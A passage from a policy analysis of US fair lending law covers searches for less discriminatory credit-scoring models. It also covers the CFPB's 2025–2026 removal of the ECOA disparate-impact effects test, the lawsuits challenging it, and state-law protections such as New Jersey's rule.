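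Some lenders are more comfortable using race only to compare models after training. This is probably safer, but it differs less from using race during training as the search grows, since a lender that trains thousands of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap has also used race to shape the result. Another lender lets developers check their models with an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because someone who used it 150 times could infer demographic information.

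### Do the gains last, and when can a lender stop?

FinRegLab cites sceptics who worry that some fairer models will not hold up when the economy or the mix of applicants changes. An algorithm may have found a pattern that narrowed the gap between groups in old data but will not recur. Lenders can test for this with loans from a later period and keep monitoring the model after they adopt it. Ordinary models can fail in the same way, so this is a reason to test every candidate rather than reject the fairer ones. But FinRegLab did not fully evaluate each alternative in its own tests, and it called for more research on whether the improvements last.

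There is also no agreed point at which a lender has searched enough. One engineer told Black, Bogen and colleagues that their firm spent a set amount on a set number of models, then treated the result as evidence that it could not have done better. Another lender often did not test models that used standard credit data, partly because it was not sure what it would change. The Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports wanted lenders to search regularly and after significant changes to the model or the economy, with more effort where disparities remained high or the model was complex.

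The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, objects in *BPI Comments on the Uses, Opportunities and Risks of AI* (2024) to heavier compliance burdens on AI models "merely because they are characterized as such". Consumer groups can reply that they ask more of lenders using AI because machine learning makes alternative models easier to produce. That is a good reason to expect these lenders to search more widely, but not to exempt traditional models, which can also have large disparities.

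A search can also fail because the model it finds helps one group at another's expense. Relman Colfax would not recommend a model that created a significant new disparity for another protected class or significantly worsened an existing one. FinRegLab reports that such conflicts occur fairly regularly. For example, a change that helps Black men may increase the disparity for white women.

### Who asks for what

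| | The search | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| National Consumer Law Center | Lenders should test models and adopt LDAs; no stated duty to search | No position |
| National Community Reinvestment Coalition, Upturn and Zest AI | Lenders should search routinely, including for models already in use | Regulators should look favourably on lenders that accept some loss |
| Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports | The CFPB should state that ECOA requires a search | "Comparably effective" |
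| Relman Colfax, for Upstart | Search when a disparity is significant and the ratio is below 0.90 | Within the uncertainty interval |

In their 2022 letter, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, Upturn and Zest AI also addressed lenders' fear that regulators would treat replacing a model with a fairer one as evidence that the old model had been unlawful. They asked the CFPB to say that it might count such efforts in a lender's favour, without promising to overlook violations or approving any particular method.

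Zest AI had a commercial reason to sign the letter, which disclosed that the company sells patented software for finding LDAs. Relman Colfax helped prepare the letter while monitoring Upstart. The signatories said they had seen significant reductions in disparities but gave no figures. FinRegLab's tests are stronger evidence, though Zest AI and other suppliers also took part in them, and JPMorgan Chase was among the funders. Upstart also has a financial interest in the argument, because it sells its model by promoting its accuracy.

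In July 2021 NCLC co-signed a coalition letter that, as quoted in the 2022 letter, urged creditors to "adopt alternative models to reduce adverse impact". This position is close to that of the groups that demand a search for such models. NCLC recommends adversarial debiasing, but it has not said that lenders must use it or which measure of accuracy should decide the outcome.

NCLC argued in 2021 that checking a model's results would not fully protect consumers unless someone also examined how the algorithm produced those results. It wanted to know whether Upstart's monitor could detect hidden proxies for race. The monitor could test individual inputs, but not the combinations of inputs that worried NCLC most.

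## How have regulators responded, and what is left of the requirement?

In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a rule under the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against discrimination in housing and home loans. The rule would have given lenders and landlords three defences against claims that an algorithm they used had a disparate impact. They could go through the model's inputs one at a time and show that none was a close substitute for a protected trait and that the model predicted risk. They could show that a recognised outside company had built the model and that they were using it as intended. Or they could have a neutral expert confirm that the model was statistically sound and that none of its inputs was a close substitute for a protected trait.

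Any one of these defences would have ended the case before the claimant could propose an LDA. NCLC joined other groups in a comment opposing the proposal, and its later filings show why such defences would trouble it. Checking inputs one at a time would miss those that act as a proxy only in combination, which worry NCLC most. The second defence would have rewarded lenders for not examining the models they buy from vendors. A lender can compare approval rates without seeing inside a model, though the defence has some merit because small lenders can rarely inspect a vendor's model.

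HUD dropped the three defences from its final rule in 2020 and replaced them with a broader one for practices that predict risk. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked that rule before it took effect, and HUD restored its earlier test in 2023.

### The CFPB moves towards a search

The CFPB relied on Upstart's own testing when it issued the company's no-action letters, but it later took a stricter position. In 2023 Patrice Ficklin, who ran its fair lending office, called "rigorous searches" for less discriminatory alternatives critical to lenders' compliance work, and worried that some firms were neglecting them. In August 2024 the CFPB responded to the same Treasury request that Williamson had answered for NCLC, writing that existing law has no exemption for new technology and that lenders' testing should include looking for less discriminatory alternatives and adopting them.

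In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the CFPB published findings from its examinations of credit-card lenders. Examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, then used freely available software to build alternative versions of the lenders' models. Some of these appeared to narrow the disparities while predicting about as well as the originals. The CFPB told the lenders to test their models, search for LDAs and document the business need each model served. It did not name the lenders, so outsiders can't check how much accuracy the alternatives lost.

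The CFPB's policy went further than NCLC's own demands, but it was easy to undo. It rested on a speech, a comment and a set of examination findings, which are not rules, and the CFPB never amended Regulation B to require lenders to search for less discriminatory models. New leadership could drop the policy on its own. Only the effects test, which had been in Regulation B since 1977, required a formal rulemaking to remove.

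### The reversal

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025) applied the policy to credit by proposing to delete the effects test and state that ECOA does not recognise it.

The CFPB gave the public 32 days to comment. It received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The CFPB therefore did not grant NCLC's fallback request to extend the soundness standard to all credit-scoring tools. It published the final rule on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21.

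The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted lending programmes that for-profit companies design for disadvantaged groups. Both changes matter to NCLC, but they have less to do with how a lender chooses its underwriting model.

The CFPB argued, among other practical points, that uncertainty about disparate impact might deter lenders from using cheaper or more innovative methods. NCLC replied that lenders themselves had defended the doctrine, and attached earlier industry comments as evidence, including a December 2020 statement from LendingClub. These comments weaken the claim that the industry as a whole wanted the change, although a letter written in 2020 can't show what lenders thought five years later.

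Other agencies have taken similar steps. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026. The FTC enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, whose untested models worry NCLC most.

### Does ECOA permit disparate impact claims?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. It has allowed them under three other laws: the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act, in *Griggs*; the law against age discrimination in employment, in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005); and the Fair Housing Act, in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). Each time, it looked at that law's wording.

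The CFPB bases its argument on that wording. The two employment laws forbid actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of a protected trait, and the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Both phrases describe the effect on the victim, regardless of the other party's intent. ECOA has no such phrase. It makes it unlawful "to discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and the other protected traits. This is the CFPB's strongest point, and the National Consumer Law Center conceded in its December 2025 comment that ECOA does not contain the employment laws' language.

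NCLC offers two replies based on the text. The first is that Congress considered narrower terms and chose to leave "discriminate" undefined, so nothing in ECOA limits it to intentional acts. The second is that Congress used the phrase "on the basis of", which NCLC reads as a reference to *Griggs*. The second reply is weak because the phrase comes from the Court's opinion, which described barriers that discriminate "on the basis of" race, and not from the passage of the employment law that the Court was interpreting. In ordinary English, the phrase also fits a deliberate act at least as well as an unintended effect.

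A better textual argument comes from *Inclusive Communities*, a case the CFPB had to explain away. The Fair Housing Act has a separate section on home loans, which makes it unlawful "to discriminate against any person" in making them available or in their terms. The Supreme Court held that this section permits disparate impact claims, even though its wording is much like ECOA's and also has no phrase about effects.

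The CFPB answers that the Court gave almost no reasons. The Court cited only an older case, *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979), about a law that withheld federal money from school districts. One sentence in that law covered both practices that "result in" the disproportionate dismissal of minority staff and districts that "otherwise engaged in discrimination", and the Court read the two parts together. The CFPB concludes that a bare ban on discrimination can cover effects only if closely connected wording does. The home-loan section sits next to the "make unavailable" section, but ECOA has no comparable wording nearby.

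That is a plausible way to reconcile the cases, but the Court did not state it as a rule in 2015. A judge could as easily conclude that "discriminate" means the same thing in two laws that both govern mortgages. Otherwise, a bank's mortgage model could violate one law through its effects while the same effects were irrelevant under the other. That would be odd, although Congress may write two laws differently.

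#### What Congress had in mind

NCLC's position is much stronger on history. Congress passed ECOA three years after *Griggs* and re-enacted the whole law in 1976 when it added race and other protected traits. The Senate committee's report on the 1976 bill said courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" as well as its motives. It named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides to applying the law, especially on who has to prove what. A House report also endorsed the effects test. The CFPB accepts that both reports support disparate impact.

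NCLC copied the Senate passage carelessly. Its comment omits several words, including "practices", so in its version courts are to look at the effects of a creditor's "motives or conduct". The accurate text, which the CFPB printed in its proposal, supports NCLC's position better.

The CFPB responds that committee reports are not law, and that a court has no reason to consult them if the statute's words are plain. It also faults the Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B before the CFPB existed, for relying solely on these reports when it adopted the effects test in 1977. Much therefore depends on whether a judge finds the word "discriminate" plain or ambiguous. If it is ambiguous, the reports are about as direct as legislative history can be.

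NCLC also points out that Congress amended ECOA in 1988, 1991 and 1996, mostly to strengthen it, and never removed disparate impact. It also cites failed bills from 1995 and 1997 that would have stopped claimants from relying on statistical disparities without further proof of intent. Failed bills are weak evidence, since most bills fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. The amendments are stronger evidence, because in *Inclusive Communities* the Court treated similar amendments to the Fair Housing Act as approval of how courts had been reading it. But when Congress amended that act, every federal appeals court to consider the question had already allowed disparate impact claims under it.

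#### What the courts have held

Appeals courts have said much less about disparate impact under ECOA. NCLC cites dozens of decisions, and trial judges have repeatedly refused to dismiss ECOA claims based on disparate impact, particularly in cases against mortgage lenders around 2008 and 2009. But in several of the appeals court decisions NCLC cites, the court only assumed that such claims were possible and decided the case on other grounds. Another appeals court decision it cites was later vacated.

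The CFPB overstated the opposite position when it wrote that neither the Supreme Court "nor any other court" had made a specific holding on disparate impact under ECOA. That is hard to reconcile with the rulings of trial judges who considered and rejected lenders' arguments based on *Smith*. Those rulings don't bind other courts, however, so a judge hearing the question today has many earlier rulings to consider but little binding authority.

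Both sides also cite *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret laws for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. NCLC correctly concludes that the CFPB cannot settle what ECOA means, but the same is true of the Federal Reserve's 1977 interpretation. NCLC's advantage is that regulators adopted the earlier interpretation within a year or so of ECOA's passage and held it for about fifty years, which a judge may find more persuasive than a recent reversal.

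The CFPB has written into Regulation B that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". It had earlier suggested a more modest change, deleting the effects test because no court had settled the matter and leaving the question to judges.

#### The argument from purpose

The CFPB also argues that disparate impact works against ECOA's aim. It says that lenders trying to avoid claims may adjust their policies to reach particular results for each group, perhaps at another group's expense, and so consider the traits the law requires them to ignore. The agency adds that a law requiring such balancing might be unconstitutional, though it draws no conclusion on that.

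This is the same worry that makes some lenders reluctant to use race in an LDA search. It applies most to a lender that tunes its model until approval rates match, and much less to one that drops an input because it adds nothing to the prediction. The old effects test didn't require equal outcomes either. NCLC argues that Congress wanted unjustified barriers removed, and much of the evidence Congress heard in the 1970s concerned such barriers. For example, some lenders refused to count a wife's income and left divorced women without a credit history of their own.

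### The lawsuits

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, DC, together with Rise Economy, a California non-profit, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. NCLC is not a plaintiff. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks the court to cancel the rule. BLDS provides statistical analysis for fair lending compliance, and SolasAI sells software that helps lenders find and reduce disparities in their models.

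The two companies have a commercial interest in disparate impact, which is also why they can sue. They say lenders are already cutting back on their services. If so, that is early evidence that some lenders tested their models mainly because the law gave them a reason to.

NFHA and the other plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA. They also say the CFPB identified no concrete problem with the old rule, did not properly analyze costs and benefits, skipped the required review of effects on small businesses and dismissed significant comments. Finally, they argue that Russell Vought, the acting director, had no lawful authority to issue the rule.

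If the court finds only that the CFPB failed to follow proper procedure, the old text could return for a while, but the agency could repeat the process more carefully. A ruling that ECOA itself permits disparate impact claims would be much harder for the CFPB to get around, unless a higher court reversed it.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. According to the Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the two sides to argue the case on written motions. The plaintiffs' opening brief was due on September 29, 2026 and the CFPB's on November 10. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027, so a decision is not close. The blog expects the loser to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, where, it says, the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

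On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit against the rule, in federal court in Massachusetts. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them, according to NCLC's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The suit challenges the same three parts of the rule. Because the two suits are in different courts, the judges could reach different answers about ECOA, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

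### What borrowers can still use

The National Consumer Law Center's 2026 article advises consumer lawyers to look beyond Regulation B. A borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA, but it can succeed only if the judge rejects the CFPB's reading of the law. ECOA also protects a creditor that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid, so lenders may have a defence for what they did while the rule was in force.

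For home loans, the Fair Housing Act is the better basis for a claim. It covers loans to buy, improve or repair a home and loans secured by one, including second mortgages and home equity lines. A successful claimant can recover damages, including punitive damages, and legal fees. In January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but NCLC points out that the claims rest on the Act and on *Inclusive Communities*, neither of which HUD can repeal. Repeal would still hurt claimants, because the regulation sets out the three steps and who must prove each one. Without it, parties would have to argue those points from the case law.

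Credit cards, car loans and personal loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act unless a home is involved. The older federal civil rights statutes require proof of intent, so disparate impact claims over these kinds of credit have to rest on state law. NCLC says every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, but only some of these statutes allow disparate impact claims. It considers those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York particularly strong, and argues that the CFPB's view of ECOA should carry little weight when a state court interprets its own state's law.

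New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to remind lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate the state's fair lending law. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

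Massachusetts had already gone further than a letter in July 2025, when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over its AI underwriting. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. The settlement required Earnest to set up testing and oversight of its models. No court ruled on the state's theory, but the settlement shows that a state can obtain much of what NCLC wants, at least from a lender willing to settle.

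#### New Jersey's rule

New Jersey has adopted the most demanding version of the requirement. Its Division on Civil Rights issued a disparate impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending and, according to state officials, automated decision tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule in September 2026. The association complains that in home lending the rule makes the business prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

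If the association describes the rule correctly, it comes close to requiring lenders to search for fairer models. A lender can hardly prove that no fairer model exists without having looked for one, and because of model multiplicity, even a long search might not be enough.

The association argues that lenders could protect themselves only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. It also objects that a claimant could rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not have to show that the gap was large. The second objection seems stronger for underwriting models, because a lender's applicants may differ greatly from the general population. No judge has ruled on either objection. If the association wins on the ground that federal law overrides the state's rule, other states' laws, which are now the main protection for borrowers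 outside the mortgage market, could be challenged on the same ground.

#### Intentional proxies

ECOA still forbids disparate treatment. Under the new commentary, that includes neutral criteria that act as proxies, if someone designed or applied them with the intention of helping or harming a protected group. A lender would still break the law by picking an input because it screens out Black applicants, but probably not if its algorithm found the same pattern without anyone intending it or knowing about it. The second situation is surely more common with a large machine-learning model. Proof of intent would also have to come from the developers' records or messages, which applicants never see.

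Lenders must also still give specific reasons for refusing credit, because the CFPB did not change that part of Regulation B. NCLC's demand that lenders rebuild or discard models whose refusals they can't explain therefore has the same legal basis as before.

The new wording could even discourage searches for fairer models, since it covers proxies meant to favour a group as well as those meant to harm one. If a developer adds an input because it raises approvals for Black applicants, a rejected white applicant could argue that the input is a proxy meant to favour Black applicants. The lender's reply that the input predicts repayment may well be a good defence, but a cautious compliance department might prefer not to run the search.
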